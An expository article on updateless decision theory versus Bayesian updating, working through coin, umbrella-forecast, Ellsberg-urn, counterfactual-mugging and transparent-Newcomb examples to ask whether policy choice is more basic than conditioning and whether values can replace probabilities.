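# Updateless decision theory and Bayesian inference: which is more basic, and whether values can replace probabilities

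## Probabilities, policies and the two claims at issue

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose under uncertainty. In the standard Bayesian theory, the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them as evidence comes in, and takes the action that does best according to the revised probabilities. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) does not revise its probabilities. It uses its original ones to choose the best plan for responding to whatever it might observe, and then carries out that plan.

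Some proponents of UDT conclude that revising one's probabilities is only a shortcut that is reliable in ordinary problems. A few go further and hold that an agent needs only values, not probabilities. Stating either claim exactly requires some formal definitions.

### The standard recipe

A possible world is one way things might turn out, described in as much detail as the problem requires. The prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to these worlds before taking any observation into account. These probabilities add up to 1.

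Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. The agent draws a coin blind and tosses it. There are three worlds: the fair coin lands heads (probability 1/4), the fair coin lands tails (1/4), and the two-headed coin lands heads (1/2). The agent sees heads. It strikes out the world with tails, which leaves 1/4 and 1/2, and divides both by their sum, 3/4, so that they again add up to 1. The probability that it drew the two-headed coin has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

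P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". For the two-headed coin, the right-hand side is (1 × 1/2) / (3/4). Updating, or conditioning, means replacing the probability of each hypothesis with its probability given what the agent has observed.

To decide what to do, the agent needs utilities as well as probabilities. Utilities are numbers that measure how good the agent considers each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a ticket costs $6 and pays $10 if the coin is two-headed, and let utility equal dollars. Before the toss, buying the ticket has an expected utility of 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 6, or −1, so the agent should refuse it. After the coin lands heads, the expected utility is 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 6, or about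 +0.67, so the agent should buy it.

A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two observations (heads, tails) and two actions (buy, refuse), there are four policies, and each has an expected utility under the prior. "Buy after heads, refuse after tails" gains 4 in the world of weight 1/2, loses 6 in a world of weight 1/4, and neither gains nor loses in the remaining world, so its expected utility is 0.5. This calculation uses no revised probabilities, but an updating agent would follow the same policy.

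### A theorem and a norm

"Bayes' rule" can refer to a theorem or a norm. The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability and relates some of an agent's probabilities to others at a single time. The norm is that an agent who learns E should adopt P(H | E) as its new probability for H. Because the theorem is not about learning, an agent can accept it without ever following the norm. Defenders of UDT do not dispute the theorem.

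The norm therefore needs its own argument. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff name dynamic consistency as its primary justification. An agent is dynamically consistent if a plan it judges best in advance still looks best when the time comes to carry it out. They note that Bayesian updating ensures this consistency and that, if updating consists in specifying new probabilities for each possible piece of evidence, only the Bayesian probabilities do so.

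UDT starts from the same requirement. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the reference entry of the forum where most of this literature appeared, presents the theory as a cure for dynamic inconsistency. The two positions can share this premise because the result about updating assumes that an agent's payoff in one world depends only on what it does there, not on what it would have done in other worlds. Many problems don't fit that assumption. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him if he steals from her. Suppose a theft lowers Alice's utility by 10 and taking revenge lowers it by another 20. Bob steals with probability 0.9 from people who let things go and 0.05 from people who retaliate. Under the prior, the forgiving policy has an expected utility of −9 and the vengeful one −1.5. But if Bob does steal, Alice updates on the theft, compares −10 with −30,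 and lets it go. No revision of her probabilities would make revenge the better choice, because it leaves her worse off in every world where the theft happens.

### Choosing the whole policy

The best-known case of this kind, counterfactual mugging, predates UDT. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced it on 19 March 2009. In it, an agent gains on average by being disposed to pay up after losing a coin toss. On 13 August Wei Dai published UDT's founding post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), which did not yet use the name. Dai described the theory as a synthesis of ideas from the LessWrong forum, and offered it because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, seemed unlikely to publish his own timeless decision theory soon. In *Updateless decision theories*, Yudkowsky credits both Dai and Nesov with inventing UDT.

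Dai wrote for the designer of an artificial agent, and treated the agent as a program that receives an input (all its memories and sense data) and must return an output. Possible worlds are programs too, and some of them call the agent's program as a subroutine. The agent works out how those worlds would run given each possible output, and returns the one whose consequences it prefers. Some worlds never present the input it received and do not otherwise depend on its response to that input. The agent can ignore these worlds because they add the same amount to the value of every option. It need not set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. An agent built this way often behaves as if it had updated its probabilities.

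In its present form the theory fits in one formula:

π* = the policy π for which Σ P(w) × U(w, π) is greatest; on observing o, do π*(o)

The sum runs over all worlds w, P is the prior, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π. The agent uses the observation o only at the end, when it looks up the action that its chosen policy assigns to o. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a more general version, which replaces P with a function that takes a policy and a complete set of world histories and returns the probability that the worlds would run that way under that policy. McAllister remarks that an agent that remembers its best policy never has to calculate an expected utility again.

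Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chose individual actions rather than whole policies. After observing o, the agent used its prior to evaluate how well things would go if it responded to o with each action. The best individual responses usually make up the best policy, but LessWrong gives a case where they may not. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

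Let q be the probability, in the agent's prior, that its counterpart says $20. Asking for $20 is then worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so a UDT 1.0 agent asks for $10 whenever q is below one third. Its counterpart reasons identically and also asks for $10, so the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20. A prior with q above one third would have led it to ask for $20, but UDT 1.0 doesn't supply such a prior. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies directly. Saying $20 on both sides of the coin is worth 20, saying $10 on both is worth 10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. UDT 1.1 therefore picks the first policy, whatever the value of q.

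In Dai's own, harsher example, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B without communicating, and each receives $10 only if their choices differ. An agent that picks single actions and assumes its copy will do the same expects to receive nothing whichever letter it picks. If it assumes its copy will do the opposite, both letters look equally good, so it settles on A. Its copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so neither receives anything. The copies can avoid this by each choosing a mapping from numbers to letters, provided they break the tie between the two good mappings in the same way.

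The formula does not specify which prior the agent should use. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, considers reading the theory as a set of retroactive commitments, chosen according to the beliefs of an earlier self who already knew some basic facts about the universe. The earlier self did not make these commitments because no real agent can think through every possible commitment at birth. Dai's prior instead represents total ignorance, before any observation, and he doubts that anyone can write down such a prior without including some information.

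### The two claims

The first claim is that updateless decision theory (UDT) is more basic than Bayesian updating. On this view, the right action after any observation is the one assigned to it by the policy that is best according to the prior. Updating is right when it leads to the same action, and only for that reason. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) describes expected utility with Bayesian updating as "just an approximation of UDT that works in most situations".

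The second claim is that an agent needs no probabilities for possible worlds, only preferences over combined outcomes. A combined outcome is a list of what happens in each possible world. One such list is "lose $6 if the fair coin lands heads, nothing if it lands tails, gain $4 if the coin is two-headed", and another is "nothing in all three". An agent that prefers the first list to the second has a reason to buy the ticket after heads, even if it has assigned no probabilities to the worlds. The bluntest statement of this claim is cousin_it's comment on *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018) that his version of UDT "doesn't have probabilities, only a utility function over combined outcomes".

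This thesis is much stronger than the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti's remark that probability does not exist. *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* (Costa, 2026) explains that he meant only that probability is not an objective property of the world. His remark leaves room for an agent's own degrees of belief, which cousin_it proposes to do without.

One can accept the first claim and reject the second. The UDT formula includes a prior P, and someone who refuses to revise it may still regard it as a statement of how likely each world is. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, takes roughly this position. He recommends maximising unconditional expected utility without updating, and then argues that once an agent has fixed its strategy, the probability of its being in a given situation does not depend on its utility function.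 Several readers disputed that argument. It is hard to accept the second claim and reject the first, because an agent with only preferences over combined outcomes has no probabilities to update, so it has to choose by policy or something very like it.

Dai's founding post is compatible with both views. If an agent's preferences about what happens in one world do not depend on what happens in the others, a condition called separability, one can represent them by a probability distribution over worlds and a utility function within each. In general, Dai wrote, one needs a single utility function over whole lists of world histories. Even this general form keeps some probabilities, because the agent cannot compute everything its choice implies. Dai had it assign probabilities to those implications using an unspecified "mathematical intuition". This is logical uncertainty, uncertainty about facts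 that follow from what one already knows but that one has not computed. He called the use of expected utility to handle it a temporary placeholder. Dropping the prior over worlds does not remove these probabilities, so anyone who says that an agent needs only values must explain them too.

By December 2009, Dai himself leaned toward an intermediate position, which keeps the weights on worlds but interprets them as how much the agent cares about each. In his reply to cousin_it, abramdemski considered probabilities, such a "caring measure" and raw utility, and doubted that the choice among them mattered to his question. It seemed to him that the same kind of argument supported all three, namely that an agent should not follow one policy when another does at least as well in every world and better in some. If he is right, the dispute over the second claim may be partly about terminology.

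### Three senses of "more basic"

Calling one rule more basic than another may mean that one can derive the second from the first. With suitable assumptions, one can derive updating from policy choice. But AlephNeil points out that in a game without forgetting, where nobody's behaviour depends on the agent's strategy, an updating agent can also solve the whole game by working backwards from the last move. In such games, one can derive each rule's answers from the other, so derivation alone doesn't make either rule more basic.

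They may mean instead that one rule covers more cases. AlephNeil says the ordinary procedure fails in two kinds of problem. In one, the agent forgets, and may face the same situation twice without knowing it. In the other, something else in the world responds to the agent's strategy before the agent has acted. Yudkowsky says that a fair test for an updating theory is one where the payoff depends only on the agent's response to what it actually observed, while UDT also applies to problems where the payoff depends on its responses to things it never observed. This counts as better coverage only if UDT answers those problems correctly. A critic who thinks that Alice, once robbed, has no reason to spend 20 on revenge will say that UDT covers more cases but gets the additional ones wrong.

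In the last sense, one theory is more basic because it explains what the other's quantities are, as the kinetic theory of gases explains what temperature is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, describes an example from decision theory, John von Neumann's construction of utility from an agent's preferences between lotteries. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms (transitivity, completeness, continuity, independence and reduction), they can be used to define utilities such that the agent always maximises expected utility. Utility is then a way of describing preferences, which are more basic. But the lotteries are themselves defined using probabilities. Anyone who holds that there are only values therefore has to construct probability from preferences, as von Neumann did utility, but without assuming any probabilities. Problems in which choosing by policy earns more money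 would not provide such a construction, however many there were.

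## An everyday decision in which the best policy agrees with Bayes' rule

A commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3. The forecast predicts either rain or dry weather, and it is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. Carrying the umbrella keeps the commuter dry but lowers their utility by 1. Getting wet lowers it by 4.

There are four worlds. In the first, rain follows a forecast of rain, with probability 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. In the second, rain follows a forecast of dry weather (0.06). In the third, a dry day follows a forecast of rain (0.14), and in the fourth, a dry day follows a forecast of dry weather (0.56). The forecast is therefore for rain with probability 0.38 and for dry weather with 0.62.

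With two forecasts and two actions, the commuter has four policies. The table shows how much each forecast contributes to each policy's expected utility, calculated using only the prior.

| Policy | Part from rain forecasts | Part from dry forecasts | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | −0.38 | −0.62 | −1 |
| Never carry | −0.96 | −0.24 | −1.2 |
| Follow the forecast | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.62 |
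| Do the reverse | −0.96 | −0.62 | −1.58 |

For example, the entry −0.96 is the utility of getting wet, −4, multiplied by the 0.24 probability that it rains after a forecast of rain. The best policy is to follow the forecast.

A commuter who uses Bayes' rule waits for the forecast before calculating the expected losses. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is 0.24/0.38, or 0.632. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 4 × 0.632, or 2.53, compared with 1 for carrying it, so the commuter carries it. After a forecast of dry weather, the probability of rain is 0.06/0.62, or 0.097. The expected loss without the umbrella is then 0.39, so the commuter leaves it at home, and both choices match the best policy.

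### Why the two methods agree

The agreement holds for any numbers, provided that the problem meets two conditions. First, the agent's payoff after an observation depends on the world and the action it then takes, not on what it would have done after a different observation. Second, the agent's policy does not affect which observation occurs.

If observations are fixed, one can sort the worlds into groups by the observation the agent makes in them, and the groups stay the same whatever the policy. If payoffs are also local, each group's contribution to the policy's value depends only on the action the policy assigns to that observation. Write u(w, a) for the utility of taking action a in world w, and define

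S(o, a) = Σ P(w) × u(w, a), summed over the worlds in which the agent observes o

The prior value of a policy π is then the sum of S(o, π(o)) over all observations o. Since the agent may pair any action with any observation, it maximizes the sum by maximizing each term. In the table, this means picking the higher number in each of the two middle columns.

The agent applies Bayes' rule by dividing S(o, a) by P(o), the probability of the observation. This turns every P(w) in the sum into P(w | o), so the result is the expected utility of a after updating on o. For a forecast of rain, −0.38 and −0.96 become −1 and −2.53. Dividing the value of every action by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, so an agent that skipped the division would make the same choices. If P(o) is zero, S(o, a) is zero for every action, so the prior value of a policy gives no guidance about o.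 Bayes' rule gives none either, because it would require dividing by zero.

Taking one observation at a time is also less work, because ten possible forecasts would give 1,024 policies but only 20 pairs of forecast and action. The shortcut fails when either condition fails. Payoffs are non-local in counterfactual mugging and in the case where the experimenter simulates the agent's answer to the other side of the coin. Alice's policy on revenge violates the other condition, because it affects whether she ever observes a theft.

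A commuter can make the best umbrella decision without following Bayes' rule. One whose probability of rain rose to 0.7 after a forecast of rain, instead of 0.632, would also carry the umbrella. But suppose the umbrella is heavier, so that carrying it has a utility of −2.6. Under the prior, carrying it after a forecast of rain now contributes −0.988 and leaving it contributes −0.96, so the best plan is to leave it. The commuter at 0.7 expects a utility of −2.8 from leaving it, and so carries it. For any other wrong probability, some utility of carrying the umbrella would lead the commuter to depart from the best plan.

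In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) proved the general result that only Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent under expected utility, provided the way of updating does not vary with the options on offer. Epstein and Schneider (2003) say it is well known that Bayes' rule and dynamic consistency are equivalent under expected utility.

Inconsistency can also cost money. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proved that dynamic consistency, Bayesian updating and immunity to Dutch books are equivalent for an agent who gives every possible history some probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. A bookmaker can make one against the commuter who goes to 0.7. Before the forecast, the bookmaker pays the commuter $6.32 for a ticket that pays $10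 if it rains, and they agree that a forecast of dry weather cancels the sale. That price is fair by the prior. If the forecast is for rain, the commuter values the ticket at $7 and buys it back, losing 68 cents whether or not it rains. The bookmaker adds a side bet, also fair by the prior, that pays the commuter 31 cents after a forecast of rain and costs 19 cents otherwise. The commuter then loses 37 cents if the forecast is for rain and 19 cents if it is for dry weather. The bookmaker must know in advance that the commuter will go to 0.7.

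Weinstein wanted to find out how much an agent loses by occasionally breaking Bayes' rule, because he thinks it sometimes has good reason to. Suppose someone is convinced that a coin's tosses are independent, with an unknown bias. If heads and tails then alternate perfectly for a long time, this person will become ever more certain that the coin is fair, because updating cannot reveal a pattern that the prior excluded. Weinstein compares strict Bayesianism to making a chess player fix a complete strategy before the game, and shows that an agent who occasionally abandons its model need not lose much. The sure loss is at most the probability it initially gave to such a change, multiplied by the most it ever has at stake. The chess comparison fits UDT at least as well, since UDT does require a complete strategy. Agreement between UDT and Bayesian updating shows only that they use the prior in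 the same way, whether or not the prior is good.

### When the value of a plan is not a sum

The derivation also used expected utility, which values a plan by adding up contributions from separate worlds. Economists have worked out what happens without it, mostly with versions of Daniel Ellsberg's urn. In Hanany and Klibanoff's version, 40 of the 120 balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a prize of 1 for drawing black to the same prize for drawing red. But if yellow also wins, they prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single probability for red fits both choices, because the first requires a probability below one third and the second requires one above it.

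Such people are ambiguity-averse, meaning they dislike bets with unknown odds. In a common model, maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set of priors and values each bet at its lowest expected utility under any of them. Hanany and Klibanoff let the probability of red range from 1/4 to 5/12. A bet on black is then worth 1/3 and a bet on red 1/4, while "red or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "black or yellow" 7/12, which matches the typical choices.

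Now suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it picks between black and red. If the ball is yellow, its pick makes no difference. If not, it faces the same decision in both problems, a prize for black or a prize for red. The problems differ only in what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow. To carry out the best plan in each, it must bet on black in one and red in the other, so its choice must depend on a payoff it can no longer receive.

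Economists call indifference to such forgone payoffs consequentialism, which is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. *Two out of three ain't bad* (Siniscalchi 2009) defines it as the requirement that an agent's preferences at any point depend only on the uncertainty that remains and the payoffs still available. The paper traces both consequentialism and dynamic consistency to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that if two plans give the same result outside some event, that result does not affect the agent's choice between them. An expected-utility agent who updates by Bayes' rule satisfies the principle and has both properties. An ambiguity-averse agent violates it and must give up at least part of one of these properties.

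Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior in its set, then after learning that the ball is not yellow it gives black a probability between 4/9 and 4/7, and red one between 3/7 and 5/9. Black has the higher minimum probability, so the agent bets on black in both problems. In the problem where yellow wins, this reduces the value of its plan from 2/3 to 7/12, so before the draw the agent would pay up to 1/12 not to hear whether the ball is yellow. The umbrella commuter, by contrast, would pay up to 0.38 for the forecast, since the best policy without it is always to carry. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, showed that for a wide class of preferences one half of dynamic consistency is equivalent to information never having negative value. Siniscalchi does not regard paying to avoid information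 as irrational. In his view the information still has value, but the agent also values being able to commit itself, and an agent that foresees its own later choices can reasonably trade one against the other.

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, and which ones it keeps depends on the problem. In the problem where yellow loses, it can keep the priors that make black at least as likely as red. Where yellow wins, it can keep those that make red at least as likely as black. It then bets as it planned in both problems. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, they defend rules of this kind as the ones an agent would want if it were choosing a rule in advance, so they treat the updating rule itself as a policy to be chosen.

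Some have tried to avoid the choice. Epstein and Schneider require dynamic consistency only for a fixed sequence of possible news, and restrict the agent's set of priors accordingly. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that dynamic consistency should concern only the contingencies that the agent itself envisages and plans for, and that it is then compatible with consequentialism even without expected utility. He takes this to justify restrictions like Epstein and Schneider's. Under such restrictions, an agent who expects to hear about yellow cannot hold just any set of priors, and Hanany and Klibanoff point out that Epstein and Schneider's model rules out the typical choices in their version of the urn.

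Dropping the sure-thing principle while keeping the rest of Savage's axioms does not help much either. *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) proved, in Weinstein's summary, that a dynamically consistent agent must be Bayesian if its decisions at any one time rest on beliefs. These beliefs are single probability distributions, so the theorem excludes Ellsberg's choices.

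The urn example has no predictors or threats, its payoffs are local, and its observations are fixed. The best plan still differs from what ordinary updating recommends, because a maxmin agent's value for a plan is not a sum over worlds. Dynamic consistency leads to Bayes' rule only with some further assumption, such as expected utility or the axioms that Epstein and Le Breton kept.

### A different rule from the same demand

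Vanessa Kosoy has made a similar point about infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that replaces the single prior with sets of probability measures and that Kosoy presented in posts co-written with Alex Appel (Filan 2021). A reader had asked why someone who has seen a coin land heads should obey a past self who still cared about tails. Kosoy replied that one could object to Bayesianism in the same way, by asking why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule when priors are subjective. Kosoy's answer was that a past self who could make its successors act well by its own standards would want dynamic consistency, which leads to Bayes' rule in the classical theory and to a new rule in infra-Bayesianism.

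The new rule keeps track of what the agent would have received if the observed event had not happened. Scale payoffs from 0 to 1, and let V(f, g) be the worst-case value, before any observation, of getting f if the event happens and g if it does not. After the event, the value of f is

[V(f, g) − V(0, g)] / [V(1, g) − V(0, g)]

With a single prior, V(f, g) is a sum of two parts. The part due to g cancels in both the numerator and the denominator, leaving the ordinary expected value of f after updating by Bayes' rule. With a set of priors, g does not cancel, because it helps determine which prior is the worst case.

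In the urn example, if yellow loses, g is 0, and after learning that the ball is not yellow the agent values black at (1/3)/(7/12), or 4/7, and red at 3/7. If yellow wins, g is 1 and V(0, 1) is 1/4, so the agent values black at (7/12 − 1/4)/(3/4), or 4/9, and red at 5/9. The agent therefore bets on black when yellow loses and on red when yellow wins, as it planned.

Economists already knew rules of this form, and Kosoy has said that an equivalent one appears in 1993 work by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* discusses a rule due to Mark Machina and Schmeidler, which ranks options by V(f, g), and objects that the updated preferences may no longer fit the agent's original model. For example, an agent that began with a set of priors may end with preferences that no set of priors can represent. Infra-Bayesianism allows for this by attaching a number to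 each measure in the set, which records the payoff the agent expected under that measure in the case now ruled out.

Kosoy's argument explains why an agent might choose this rule in advance, but it will not persuade someone who sees no reason to obey a past self. That person could reject this defence of Bayes' rule for the same reason. Kosoy also allows for exceptions where a past self has reason to trust its successor's reasoning more than its own, for instance if the successor will have run computations that the past self could not.

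### Updating for the sake of accuracy

The arguments so far justify updating by its effects on what an agent does. Many philosophers think this is the wrong kind of reason. Someone with nothing at stake in whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday should still revise their opinion on seeing a weather report. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that conditioning is justified because it maximises expected accuracy. On their account, before the evidence arrives, an agent should expect conditioning to give it probabilities closer to the truth than any other rule would. Schwarz, in *Posts on: Bayesianism*, counts this among the traditional virtues of conditioning.

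The forecast can illustrate the argument. Measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance between the commuter's probability of rain and the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. This is the Brier score, a standard way of grading weather forecasts. If the commuter plans to adopt probability x after a forecast of rain and y after a forecast of dry weather, the expected penalty is

0.24(1 − x)² + 0.14x² + 0.06(1 − y)² + 0.56y²

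The expected penalty is lowest, about 0.143, at x = 0.632 and y = 0.097, the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Ignoring the forecast and staying at 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Treating the forecast's reliability as the probability of rain, so that x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, gives 0.16.

The result depends on the measure of inaccuracy. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the best plan would be to become certain of rain after a forecast of rain and certain of dry weather after the other forecast. Defenders of the argument therefore require a measure under which people expect whatever probability they hold to score better than any alternative. The Brier score is such a measure, but defenders still have to justify the requirement.

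The accuracy argument is formally a choice of policy, in which the "actions" are probabilities to adopt, the utility is accuracy, and the agent uses its prior to compare complete plans for responding to evidence. Like the umbrella calculation, it works because the penalty after each forecast depends only on the probability adopted there, and the plan does not affect the forecast. This would change if a newspaper supplied forecasts only to readers who would never raise their probability of rain above 0.6 on seeing a forecast of rain. A reader who would condition on the forecast would not receive one, and would stay at 0.3 with an expected penalty of 0.21. A reader who would stop at 0.6 would get the forecasts and could reduce the expected penalty to about 0.143. Expected accuracy would then favour a plan that breaks Bayes' rule.

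A defender of conditioning can reply that this reader is accepting a bribe, and that once the reader has seen the forecast of rain, the evidence supports 0.632 whatever the newspaper's terms. This is reasonable as a claim about evidence, but it relies on a direct judgement about what the evidence supports and gives up the claim that conditioning is right because it is the most accurate plan. A proponent of UDT can accept the accuracy argument as it stands, as another case in which the best policy is usually to update. Someone who holds that an agent needs no probabilities can reject the argument's starting point, because calculating a plan's expected accuracy requires a prior.

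## Counterfactual mugging, where updating and the best policy disagree

A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega predicts reliably and never lies. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* and added conditions that rule out the easy reasons for paying. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract to pay beforehand. It will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so even if physics includes many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in practically all of them, and practically no other copies of the agent receive the $10,000.

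If utility equals dollars, the policy of paying on tails is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100, or $4,950, under the prior, and refusing is worth $0. An agent that updates on tails gives heads a probability of zero. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0, so the agent refuses.

Counterfactual mugging meets one of the two conditions under which updating agrees with the best policy, because the agent's policy has no effect on how the coin lands. It fails the other condition, that payoffs be local, because what the agent receives on heads depends on what it would do on tails. Switching from refusing to paying changes the tails part of the policy's value from 0 to −50 and the heads part from 0 to 5,000. An agent that updates on tails leaves the heads part out of the comparison.

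Causal and evidential decision theory, the two main theories in academic philosophy, also recommend refusing, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, and paying would only cause the agent to lose $100. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, learning that it had paid would be bad news.

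A reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar version. A company is selling the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize at $100 each, and one of them must win. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him. Other readers replied that repaying Bob protects a friendship, and that Bob might well have given you the prize even if you wouldn't have reimbursed him for a losing ticket. Without these features, the intuition that you should pay is much weaker.

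### How much the other world has to matter

Wei Dai has suggested a variant that tests how much weight an agent that has seen tails still gives to what would have happened on heads. Suppose the agent counts a dollar there as k dollars here. It chooses as UDT does if k is 1, and as an updating agent does if k is 0. Heads and tails were equally likely, so it pays Nesov's Omega whenever 10,000k is greater than 100, or k is above 0.01.

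In Dai's variant, the prize on heads is only $101. The agent now pays only if 101k is greater than 100, so k must be above about 0.99. A fully updateless agent still pays, for an average gain of 50 cents. Someone who would pay in Nesov's problem but not in Dai's has an intermediate k, and so isn't following UDT. They are also dynamically inconsistent, because before the toss they would favour paying in both problems, but after tails they would refuse to pay in Dai's. Dai takes the intermediate position seriously because he finds full updatelessness hard to reconcile with selfish values.

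The large prize in the original problem therefore makes UDT look better supported than it is. Someone inclined to pay $100 for a counterfactual $10,000 may care only a little about the world where the coin landed the other way.

A symmetric variant supports paying without using probabilities. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent that pays on both sides gains $9,900, while one that refuses on both sides gets nothing. A causal decision theorist still refuses after seeing either side, because it reasons that paying costs $100 and that the prize depends on a disposition it can no longer affect.

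An agent that uses evidential decision theory may avoid this result. If it expects to make the same decision whichever way the coin lands, its payment is evidence that it would also have paid on the other side, and so that it will receive the prize. It can then pay even after updating. But the agent sees different things on the two sides, so its decisions may differ, and the link between them is weaker still if Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads.

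### Transparent boxes

The other condition for agreement fails in the transparent Newcomb problem. Omega shows the agent two transparent boxes, a small one containing money and a large one that is either full or empty. The agent may take both boxes or only the large one. Omega has filled the large box or left it empty based on a prediction of what the agent would do.

Suppose the small box holds $1,000 and the large box, when full, $1,000,000. The best policy depends on which prediction Omega uses. Under a full-box rule, Omega fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. Under an empty-box rule, it does so if the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty. Under a both-cases rule, the agent must be disposed to leave the small box in both situations. With a perfect predictor, the four policies earn these amounts:

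| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever an updating agent sees, taking the small box adds $1,000, so it always takes both boxes. Under every rule it earns $1,000, while some other policy earns at least $1,000,000. Payoffs are local, because once the boxes' contents are settled, the payoff depends only on what the agent takes. But the agent's policy determines whether it sees a full box or an empty one.

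Abram Demski uses this problem in *Coherent Care*, an essay for friends who did not see the appeal of UDT. He states the full-box rule, but his analysis recommends leaving the small box even when the large one is empty. A reader objected that an agent facing an empty large box should obviously take both, and under the full-box rule the reader is right. Leaving the small box when the large one is empty gains nothing, and the two policies tie only because a perfect predictor never shows an empty box to an agent following either one. If Omega wrongly left the large box empty 1% of the time, taking both when it was empty would be worth an extra $10 on average.

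Demski's advice is the unique best policy under the both-cases rule. Under the empty-box rule, the agent should leave the small box when the large one is empty, but take both when the large one is full. Demski mentions such variations in a footnote and says they make little difference on most theories. They don't affect the disagreement between updating and policy choice, but they do change which policy is best.

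### Whether the theories answer different questions

The table ranks policies, so a critic who thinks decision theory is about ranking acts can accept every number in it and still take both boxes. William MacAskill argued along these lines in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) had proposed the theory he criticized, a close relative of UDT in which an agent compares what would happen if its decision procedure gave different outputs.

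MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, a standard for judging acts, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing them. For example, even if the criterion is how much good an act does, someone may do more good by always keeping promises than by calculating the consequences of each one. MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory is "not playing the same game" as causal and evidential decision theory, because its advocates are looking for the best procedure, while the other two are criteria for judging acts.

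He suggests that one can have both. Under what he calls global causal decision theory, one judges acts, rules and characters separately, each by its own effects. It may then be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, yet wrong to cooperate on a given occasion. Demski reports that Daniel Herrmann holds a similar view, and compares it to Cole Wyeth's in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Wyeth's later post, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, defines action theory as the study of the best action, and policy theory as the study of the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly. Schwarz makes a related point about the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which the large box is opaque. Everyone agrees that an agent able to bind itself beforehand to taking one box should do so, but its later self then carries out the plan without making a decision.

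This division works well if the agent knows about the problem in advance, but Nesov's agent does not. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, argues that global causal decision theory therefore fails on counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. By the time the agent first thinks about Omega, it already knows the coin landed tails. If it judges dispositions by its present beliefs, a disposition to pay Omega costs $100 and brings in nothing. The agent finds that the disposition is worth $4,950 only if it uses probabilities it no longer holds. Distinguishing policies from acts therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because someone who evaluates only policies must still decide whether to update first.

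The post offers a different reconciliation, in which an agent resolves, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. The agent then behaves as UDT recommends, but we don't have to call its individual acts rational. The post's author finds this framing useful for persuading sceptics, but doesn't personally prefer it.

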